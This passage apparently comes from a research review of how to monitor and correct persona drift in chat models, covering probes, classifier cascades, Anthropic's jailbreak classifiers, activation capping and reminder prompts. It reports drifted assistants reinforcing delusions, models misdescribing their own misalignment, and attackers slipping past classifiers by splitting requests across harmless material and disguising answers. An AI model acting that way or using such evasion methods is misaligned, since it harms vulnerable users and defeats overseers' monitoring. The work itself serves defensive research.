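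The models did react to doubt inserted from outside. When Theron replaced both percentages at the first wrong step with 10%, Llama then reached the right answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 10.6% when the percentages were 95%. But on correct solutions, the same change reduced Llama's success from 81.8% to 68.8%.

A monitor that inserts doubt therefore has to be right often enough. If π is the share of its alarms that are correct, the average change in Llama's success per alarm, in percentage points, is

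10.2π − 13.0(1 − π),

which is positive only if π is above 13.0 / 23.2 ≈ 56%. The threshold was 36% for Qwen2.5 7B and 67% for Mistral 7B. Precision this high is hard to reach when drift is rare. A monitor that raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones is right only 15% of the time.

Stated confidence is not the only measure available. The operator can calculate the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, using the entropy

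H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If four tokens have a probability of 25% each, H is about 1.39. If one has 97% and three have 1% each, H is only 0.17.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tracked entropy through answers that contained made-up facts. In Qwen3 models, entropy rose sharply at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token, while disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which is how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another one than for the first in a series.

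A likely explanation is that a false claim, once written, makes text consistent with it easy to predict. The same could happen in drift: once the assistant has agreed that the letters in the electrician's meter readings are a message, a sentence about who sent it becomes easy to predict. If so, an uncertainty measure would work best at the first wrong step, when a gradual drift has barely begun. However, the semantic entropy comparison covered only fabrications, so it does not show how well the measure would separate fabrications from true claims.

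### When the judge reads what moved the model

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mistakes in code, reasoning or facts. Drift should be easier to judge in one respect, because recognising it often takes no special knowledge. Anyone who read only turn twelve of the electrician's conversation would be alarmed. But it should also be harder, because the model has to judge its drift from within the conversation that caused it.

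Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested something close to this. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Shnaidman then tried to undo the effect in various ways, and compared the model's answers with those it gave in a clean conversation. With seven models and two sets of questions, there were 14 combinations. These are the numbers in which the model's behaviour returned to normal:

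| Attempted repair | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| Retraction by the user, a stronger instruction to ignore the pressure, or a request that the model verify its answer | 2–3 of 14 each |
| Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Rebuilding the task from the facts | 12 of 14 |
| Removing the misleading turns entirely | 14 of 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, because removing the misleading turns nearly recreates the clean conversation. The more informative result is that asking a model to check itself (self-verification) usually failed while those turns were still there. In further tests on five combinations, removing some of the misleading turns helped, but behaviour returned fully to normal only when all of them were gone.

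Shnaidman's criterion for success was strict, so some results counted as failures were partial recoveries. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and were answering factual questions rather than judging a conversation. This is still the best available evidence that a misled model will also misjudge, and it gives reason to expect that the electrician's assistant would have approved its own replies on turn eleven.

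A fresh context may not remove this influence. Unlike a code reviewer, who needs only the code, a judge of drift usually needs to read the conversation, including whatever persuaded the model. Moving the transcript to a new conversation should reduce self-attribution bias, because the replies look like somebody else's work, but the persuasive text is still there. Leaving out the user's messages would remove that text, but it could also make drift harder to recognize. Lu and colleagues reported that Qwen promised to stay with a withdrawn user forever, which might look merely affectionate without the user's messages.

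A neutral summary, preferably written by a model that has not taken part in the conversation, is a possible compromise. However, summaries did not reset the drift in the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied.

An operator could also give the judge reliable outside information. When Shnaidman left the misleading conversation in place but added trusted evidence about the question, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. That evidence came from the benchmark, and there is no equivalent answer key for drift. The operator could at least show the judge the original system prompt alongside the reply and ask it to compare them.

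Asking the model to state its rules is not enough. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven recent models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation for 3 to 12 turns. They then made two copies of the conversation. In one, the user asked the next ordinary question, and in the other, the user asked the model to restate the rule.

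In 88.6% of the cases where a model failed to comply, it could still state the rule correctly. The figure fell only to 84.4% without Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the least reliable of the seven models. A monitor that asked a drifted model about its role could therefore get a perfect answer. Asking whether the latest reply followed the rule would be better, but that is a harder question, and this recall test did not include it.

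### Can models report a change in themselves?

Some evidence suggests that models can judge their own drift. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which is known as *emergent misalignment*. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models rate themselves as more harmful than the original models do, and that these ratings correlate strongly with their measured behaviour.

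A model's ability to judge its own drift depends on the training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on different harmful data. They then repeatedly asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better.

The versions trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security data or legal data chose the aligned description every time. Yet when these three versions answered each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

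When the insecure-code version had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time for harmless answers but only 14% of the time for harmful ones. A model's character can evidently change while its self-description stays much the same. Numerical self-ratings did show some of the change, with these three versions rating themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), compared with 0.04 for the original model.

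Training had changed these models, whereas a drifting model keeps the same weights. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) reports the closest test in conversation. Small models held 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, Martorell copied the conversation and asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy or interested it was, from 0 to 9. A probe measured the corresponding direction in the activations just before the question.

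The digit the model chose hardly varied, so Martorell averaged all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 60% to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 6. The average is 7.2. If the probabilities change to 50%, 5% and 45%, the average falls to 6.6, although the model would still answer 7. In Llama 3.2 3B, this average followed the probe moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76. An operator needs access to the token probabilities to calculate this average.

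*Don't Ask*, a revised version of the study, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Asking the question changed the model's activations, and the ratings mainly reflected its state after the question, while an operator would want to measure its state before. A rating often matched the probe for another state better than the probe for its own. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better at this.

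A question about drift could cause the same problem, even though persona drift is different from happiness and interest. The model processes "Are you still acting as an assistant?" like any other user message, so the question could move the model along the Assistant Axis before it answers.

Models may do better when they judge specific statements. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models that received three facts about a user and wrote texts such as a dating profile. In a separate turn, the models classified each claim they had made about the user as supported or not. These self-audits carried useful information, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.83 against an independent judge's verdicts.

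The models still flagged too few of their unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 48.7%. Across the 12 models, those that flagged the least tended to fabricate the most, although this correlation is uncertain with so few models. An operator could use a self-audit to choose which replies to check first, but not to estimate how often a model drifts or to compare models.

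### More reliable self-reports

The simplest improvement is to have the model judge its replies in a fresh context, as Khullar and colleagues recommend. This takes more computation but no training. The operator should put the replies inside a user message, since just saying that another model wrote them makes little difference.

Adding a word such as "Wait" takes less compute and can work in the middle of a reply. But if the software added it after every sentence, the model might also abandon good answers, as Theron's models did when faced with unjustified doubt.

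Training can help too. Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76.0% with training on only 5,306 examples of corrected errors. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on to a model's weights that lets the model describe its own behaviour. The developers implanted known behaviours in many copies of a model, trained the add-on to report them, and found that it also worked on models altered in other ways. But it had a high false positive rate, because it tended to report behaviours from its training data in models that didn't have them. That would be a serious weakness in a monitor for something as rare as drift.

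OpenAI's confessions method also relies on training, but the model writes its confession in the same conversation, where self-attribution bias is strongest. An operator would need to test the method on conversations in which the model had already drifted.

The operator can also ask a question that doesn't require the model to judge its own drift, as Ding and colleagues did when they asked coding agents about their favourite programming language. The way an agent answers can reveal drift that it has not detected. To check the judge model's scores, the researchers also described each answer by six features that a program can measure, including hedging, line breaks and length. A live monitor could use the same features, but an operator would first have to measure how much they vary in conversations that have not drifted.

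## Does a probe backed by a separate classifier do better than either alone?

When drift is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 drifts harmfully, a monitor as good as Kulkarni's best probe, with a detection rate of 89.4% and a false positive rate of 2.4%, would raise about 89 true alarms and 2,398 false ones in 100,000 conversations. Under 4% of its alarms would be correct.

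A *cascade* reduces this problem by sending doubtful cases from a monitor that uses little compute to a second one that uses more. If the second monitor confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, 80 true alarms and 48 false ones remain, so about 63% of the remaining alarms are correct. But the pair detects only 80% of drifting conversations, because the second monitor rejects some true alarms and never receives the cases that the first one missed.

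The 2% figure applies if the two monitors' errors are independent. But the first monitor's false alarms are harmless conversations that resemble drift, such as a novelist's long discussion of a character who hears voices, so the second monitor may flag them too. If it confirmed 20% of them, 480 false alarms would remain and only 14% of alarms would be correct.

### When two monitors make the same mistakes

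If two monitors each miss a share p of drifting conversations, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide). When each misses 10%, both miss 1% if ρ is 0 and 5.5% if ρ is 0.5. The same formula works for false alarms. This table assumes that each monitor also flags 2% of harmless conversations:

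| Rule for raising an alarm | Error | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor flags | drift missed | 1% | 5.5% |
| Either monitor flags | harmless conversations flagged | 3.96% | 2.98% |
| Both monitors flag | drift missed | 19% | 14.5% |
| Both monitors flag | harmless conversations flagged | 0.04% | 1.02% |

Shared misses are therefore most harmful when the operator adds a second monitor to catch what the first one overlooks. In a cascade that requires both monitors to agree, shared misses slightly improve detection, but shared false alarms make false alarms about 25 times as common.

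### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed evidence on combining monitors comes from Anthropic's protection of its Claude models against misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used two separate classifiers, either of which could stop the exchange. One checked the user's prompt, and the other predicted at every token of the reply whether the complete reply would be harmful. A language model wrote the training examples from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content.

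The researchers tested the classifiers on prompts from red-teamers, people paid to try to break the system. Claude's safety training alone let about 14% of these attacks succeed. Adding the prompt classifier cut that to 2%, and adding both cut it to 0.5%.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for ordinary use. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, no one found a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on the great majority of forbidden questions. A later, more practical version, trained only on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic has since replaced this design, so its overhead is a poor guide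 to how much computation monitoring requires now.

### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past checks that examined prompts and replies separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the prompt. Neither the prompt nor the reply then looked harmful by itself.

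Their *exchange classifier* closes some of this gap by scoring the reply in the context of the prompt. It scores the prompt first, then each new batch of tokens together with everything before it, and it can stop the reply at any point. Drift monitors need this context too, as Qwen's promise to a withdrawn user showed.

The researchers used a cascade to offset the exchange classifier's higher compute use. A smaller text classifier, which needed about a third of the compute, screened every exchange and sent roughly 10% to a larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall compute use fell by a factor of 5.4, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because updating the larger classifier had already cut compute use by a factor of three.

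The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed all the traffic. A probe could do the same screening with almost no compute.

### Training a probe on whole exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe that uses activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. At each token t, the probe computes a raw score, or *logit*, zₜ = w · hₜ + b. They changed the usual training method in two ways.

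They first averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If one odd token scores 8 and the other 15 in the window each score −2, the average is −1.375, which is still on the harmless side of zero. In live use, the probe replaces this window with a moving average, which needs only one stored number per conversation. Both kinds of smoothing delay the alarm somewhat.

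The other change addresses the problem that a single label for a whole exchange also marks its innocent opening as harmful. The researchers weighted the training penalty at each token by how harmful the probe judged the text to be at that point:

L = Σ wₜ ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ).

The second sum runs over all scored positions s in the exchange. The penalty ℓₜ is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p = σ(z̄ₜ) is the probe's predicted probability of harm. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

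For example, take an exchange with only three scored positions and smoothed logits of −3, −2 and 4. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight, with this effect on the total penalty:

| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless, but if the exchange is harmless, it receives a large penalty for the score of 4, which could have stopped the reply in live use.

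Each change alone reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. The researchers tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training, with every monitor's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With all layers, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the classifier built on Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

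### How the combined system performed

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation. If its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku-based classifier, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the system refuses when the result is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the reply continues. If the probe gives 5 and the classifier still gives −4, the result is 2.75 − 1.8 = 0.95, and the system refuses. In a simple cascade, the classifier's score would have decided the outcome, and the reply would have continued.

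Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They set the compute used by the older pair of classifiers to 100 and report overhead on that scale, so the figures are not percentages of the compute used to run Claude. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative overhead | Live queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
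|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Anthropic estimates it would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4. That fits the 2025 figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

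The exchange classifier and the earlier cascade both refused a smaller share of queries than the system did, although the rates come from different periods. Anthropic describes the fall from the original system's 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is only about a third.

The refusal rate comes from a month of *shadow deployment* on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the monitor scored live traffic without acting on the results. For every 100,000 queries, the probe escalated about 5,500 (5.5%), and the combined score would have refused 50 of those and cleared the other 99%. The roughly 1% refused is below the 2% of false alarms assumed in the opening example, and it already includes any errors the two monitors share. The number of harmful cases they cleared by mistake is unknown because nobody had labelled the traffic.

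The red-team results look strong but are based on very few discoveries. If the final system were as weak as the older pair, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but would see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. However, the final system's attackers had sample questions and scoring guides that would have helped them, and they still found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

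Later products have had more trouble with false alarms. When safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, the system falls back to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. These rates aren't directly comparable with the January system's, because the Fable 5 safeguards cover more subjects and a session can contain many queries. Still, other systems of this type may not achieve a rate of 0.05%.

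### Do the probe and the classifier fail on the same cases?

A probe and a text classifier have different inputs, so they might make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by comparing how monitors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier was lower than the correlation between two text classifiers of different sizes. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the pair of text classifiers, which uses more compute.

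This is the best available evidence that a probe adds something a second text classifier would not. The improvement from averaging is especially relevant because averaging two monitors with identical errors would not improve on either. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test set, which favours every combination, but equal weights worked nearly as well when combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier.

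The rank correlation is harder to interpret because it covers all the jailbreak attempts, including easy ones that both monitors catch. It therefore can't simply replace ρ in the formula for shared misses. Two monitors could agree on most cases and disagree on the few difficult ones, or the reverse. The comparison is also a weak test, since two text classifiers trained on the same data should resemble each other.

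The model's own judgement can provide another layer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. It has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so its errors must differ from theirs to some extent. But detecting misuse mainly requires Claude to judge what the user wants, while detecting drift would require it to judge its own conduct in the conversation where it drifted, which models do badly.

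Two monitors can also fail together because of the software around them, even if their errors are statistically independent. During the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues found that an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a larger failure, in which a set of contractor exchanges went without the biological-weapons classifiers for 11 months.

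A cascade fails if the probe stops escalating conversations, because the classifier then receives none to check. Shire and Kim found that one model update halved a probe's detection rate at a fixed threshold. An operator could watch for a sudden change in the escalation rate after each update, and send a small random sample of unflagged conversations to the classifier to find cases the probe missed.

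### Asking for a second opinion only when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to Flash, which alone decides whether to flag them. Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends every high score to its classifier for confirmation.

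To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a policy that sends every prompt to Flash. They then switch prompts with extreme scores to the probe, starting with the switches that add the least error per Flash call saved. Sometimes a switch reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies prompts that Flash gets wrong.

The best cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Flash's error alone was 2.04%, and the probe's was 2.64%. These errors are weighted averages that count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities might rank the three differently.

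Sending more prompts to Flash reduced the error up to a point, then increased it. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as about 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The one-fiftieth figure may belong to a cheaper setting that already beat Flash.

The accuracy advantage is uncertain because the error bars for most settings overlap. The researchers also plotted the cascade's results by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to overstate how well the best one performs. The cost saving is much more certain, since it comes from using Flash on so few prompts.

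The cascade can also miss attacks that Flash would have caught. On its own, the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash. Flash can correct a miss only if the probe's score falls between the thresholds, so an attack that the probe confidently classifies as harmless gets through. This is the most likely kind of failure when every message in a conversation looks innocent.

### What would have to change for drift

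Anthropic and Google designed their systems to stop misuse, and neither paper tests drift. The results show that a probe can screen traffic for a text classifier with little compute, and that the combination can be more accurate than either alone. An operator would need different labels, thresholds and memory to use the same design for drift.

Whether a reply has drifted depends on the assigned role, so each training example would need to include the system prompt and a label that takes it into account. Instructions for making a chemical weapon, by contrast, are forbidden in almost any conversation, so the same constitution can be used for all of them.

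The weighted loss may also train a drift probe to flag drift late. In a conversation labelled as drifting, the loss gives most of the weight to the highest scores, which presumably occur where the drift is blatant. A probe could therefore do well in training by recognising turn twelve of the electrician's conversation while learning little from turn seven. Labels for each turn, like those Kulkarni used, would train it on both.

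At a refusal rate of 0.05% per query, about 1% of harmless 20-query conversations would have at least one false alarm if errors were independent. If one conversation in 1,000 drifts, only 9% of flagged conversations would be true cases, even if the system caught every one that drifted. The operator should therefore set the threshold using complete conversations.

The range of scores that triggers an escalation also affects how much traffic reaches the next stage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 escalates scores from 0 to 0.30, which could include most harmless traffic.

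The probe's moving average smooths over a few tokens, so by the end of a 300-token reply it retains almost nothing from the previous turn. To track drift across turns, the operator could keep a running total of the probe's scores, such as a cumulative sum (CUSUM), and escalate to the classifier when the total crosses a threshold, even if no single reply is alarming. The classifier would then need the earlier turns too, or it might dismiss the alarm because the latest reply is acceptable.

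Those earlier turns make escalation more expensive. If c₁ is the cost of the first monitor, c₂ the cost of the second and α the share of cases escalated, a cascade costs

c₁ + αc₂

per case. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that go beyond their instructions, used a free pattern-matching program in front of a language model. The program escalated 25.8% of steps and so cut the cost by 74.2%. The saving hardly changed with the share of misbehaving agents, because harmless steps determined how often the program was unsure.

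For long conversations, the saving can be much smaller than α suggests, because a classifier that runs only occasionally has no cache of the earlier turns. In the 20-turn example from the discussion of costs, a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 4 trillion operations per turn with a cache and 42 trillion without. Escalating a random 5.5% of turns would take an average of 0.055 × 42 ≈ 2.3 trillion operations per turn, which is about 42% less than running the cached classifier on every turn. The escalation rate alone would suggest a saving of 94.5%. Escalations late in a conversation, where drift is more likely, would need more computation, although the classifier could reduce this by keeping its cache for a conversation it had just checked.

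An operator can measure how often a probe and a classifier make the same errors before relying on the combination. Suppose each misses 20 of 200 labelled drifting conversations. If their misses are independent, about two conversations should escape both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 11 should. Counting the harmless conversations that both flag would show how many of the probe's false alarms the classifier is likely to confirm, but this would take several thousand harmless conversations because each monitor should flag very few.

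## What can be done when drift is detected mid-conversation?

In the electrician's conversation, an alarm on turn seven would give the operator five turns to act before the assistant says yes, while one in the middle of turn twelve would leave a fraction of a second. The right response depends on how early the alarm comes and how often it is false, because a measure that helps a drifting user can annoy or hurt someone whose conversation was fine.

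| Response | When the alarm has to come | What a false alarm costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | within a few tokens, or within a sentence if the operator holds text back | the rest of a good answer |
| Regenerate the answer | before the user has read much of it | a wait, and possibly a blander answer |
| Restate the instructions | before the next reply begins | usually no more than a stiffer reply |
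| Change the activations | at every token, while the model computes it | a change of tone, or a weaker performance in a role |
| Hand over to another model | before the next reply begins | a new voice, and perhaps a less capable model |
| Hand over to a person | within minutes | a wait, and a stranger reading private messages |
| Log for later review | within days | some privacy, if a person reads the log |

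Stopping the response requires one of the fastest monitors and does the most damage when the alarm is false. It also leaves the conversation history unchanged, so if the electrician repeats his question, the model will answer from it again.

Regenerating has that problem too. If each attempt independently has a probability p of producing another drifted reply, three attempts all fail with probability p³, which is 12.5% if p is 50% and 86% if p is 95%. The 50% figure matches how often Qwen, playing a broker of inside information, eventually refused to help with a fake passport. After eleven turns of growing agreement, the electrician's assistant could be closer to 95%. A false alarm that discards 200 tokens, however, wastes only four seconds at 50 tokens a second.

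Another model that takes over the conversation can also drift if it receives the whole transcript. Most of the models that Ding and colleagues compared drifted after receiving a coding session that a Claude model had written. Giving the new model a neutral summary instead might reduce the drift, since such a summary usually restored normal answers in Shnaidman's tests.

A person can do things a model can't, such as phone the user, but staff time is limited. At five minutes each, reviewing the 90 true alarms and 495 false ones in the earlier example would take about 49 hours, 41 of them spent on false alarms.

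If drift is only logged, the monitor can be slow and have a low threshold, because logging doesn't interrupt the user. Logging helps the person whose conversation went wrong only if someone follows up. It is mainly useful for measuring the monitor's errors and collecting the turn-by-turn labels that drift detectors lack.

### Activation capping

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed a way to correct persona drift inside the model as it writes. *Activation capping* limits how far the model's activations can move away from the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. At each chosen layer, it updates the activation vector h of every token by the rule

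h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it, and τ is the minimum allowed projection. If the projection is at or above τ, the min term is 0 and h stays the same. If it is below τ, the term is negative, and subtracting it adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ.

The axis in the earlier example was (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Let τ be 3, and take the drifted reply h = (2, −1):

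1. The projection is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0.
2. This is below the minimum, so min(1.0 − 3, 0) = −2.
3. The new vector is (2, −1) + 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.6, 0.2).
4. Its projection is 3.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.0, exactly the minimum.

The update moves h only along the axis, so the earlier vector (0, 5), which also scores 3.0, passes unchanged.

To choose the minimum, τ, the researchers projected 912,000 responses that the models gave as the default assistant or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving abilities. They add that the average assistant response lies near this percentile. But most of the responses came from role-play prompts and should score lower than the assistant's, which would put the assistant's average at a high percentile. The researchers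 may have counted percentiles from the assistant's end. If the minimum is close to the assistant's average, capping also makes small changes to many ordinary replies.

Capping helped only when it covered several neighbouring layers at once. The researchers computed a separate axis for each layer and tried blocks of different widths and depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

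Capping doesn't need a separate drift detector because the rule checks every token. Anthropic prefers it to constantly pushing the model towards the assistant persona, which could reduce the model's abilities.

### How well capping works

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. The paper reports that harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. According to *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the rate fell from 83% to 41% for Qwen (a 51% reduction) and from 65% to 33% for Llama (49%), so "about half" is the better description. The capped models were still far from safe on these prompts. Without a jailbreak, the models in the study gave harmful answers to only 0.5–4.5% of the same kinds of question.

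Capping did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities. Qwen's score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, rose from 83.1% to 84.1%. Scores for following instructions and general knowledge also did not noticeably drop. Gains this small mean little, since running the experiments in vLLM instead of a research library produced differences of 2–3%. The researchers also chose the layers and the minimum using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, which makes the reported trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new data.

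The case studies are closer to ordinary drift. The researchers replayed four conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on:

- As the broker of inside information, Qwen still played the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.
- With the user who believed the model was conscious, Qwen hedged and no longer encouraged the delusion.
- With the user who was withdrawing from everyone, Qwen stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people.
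- With the user who spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama recognised signs of serious distress.

Four conversations are too few to establish a success rate. The users' messages were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't react to the changed replies as real users would have. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to treat people at risk.

Capping was also active from the first turn, so the case studies don't show whether it can correct a conversation that has already drifted. If an operator switched it on at turn ten, the KV cache would still contain keys and values computed without capping. The server could reprocess the history with capping, but the earlier replies would still be in the text, including the ones that agreed with the user.

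Later studies raise doubts about how much the axis controls. Ding and colleagues failed to restore Qwen's manner by pushing it back along the axis, but they used constant steering rather than capping. *Social Priors* (2026) used capping in experiments on how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation. The difference in expected money transfers was 2.263 with capping and 1.766 without, so capping did not remove the effect. According to the paper, capping also changed the measurements and may have left other changes of persona in place.

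### What capping might suppress

Some users want the model to leave its default character. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes young people who use the chatbot service Character.AI for creative writing, stories with several characters and venting. The broker example suggests a capped model can still take on a role, but Lu and colleagues' benchmarks did not include fiction or companionship. Requests to write in a particular author's voice lower the projection, so capping could make such writing blander.

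Some roles may also benefit users. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that mentor and supportive friend roles were associated with better short-term mood in users in every vulnerability group. Results for romantic companions were mixed and not statistically significant. A mentor probably sits fairly close to the assistant on the axis, so capping might weaken the friend role but leave the mentor role unchanged. The axis can't distinguish a comforting friend from a harmful one at the same distance from the assistant.

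Language is a more immediate problem. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compared Qwen's default state in 31 languages with the minimum calibrated in English, and only English was above it. In the other 30, capping would act on the model's normal replies, most strongly in languages with little training text. It would also push in a partly wrong direction, since the axis built from Swahili responses has a cosine similarity of only 0.378 with the English one. The study measured positions but did not run the cap, so the effect on actual replies is unknown.

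### Reminders against persona drift

An operator without access to activations can still add text to the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of doing so, using a persona quite unlike the default assistant. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, and another model played the friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's.

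After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms from an ADHD questionnaire, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Drift lowered the score because the student gradually stopped showing the persona's symptoms.

The researchers varied both the content and the timing of the added text. The content was one of the following:

- the complete description of the persona;
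- a two-sentence reminder to remember the persona in the system prompt;
- a new instruction of two to four sentences, written by a monitor model that received the persona, the last four messages and a list of which symptoms had become too weak or too strong.

The first two came either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its level at the first check. The specific instruction came only after a shift of that size. Each message stayed in the context only for the student's next reply. A control group received no messages.

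| Added text | Timing | Median number of messages | Average score at turn 4 | Average score at turn 28 | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona | fixed | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder | fixed | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona | after an alarm | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | after an alarm | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
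| Specific instruction | after an alarm | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

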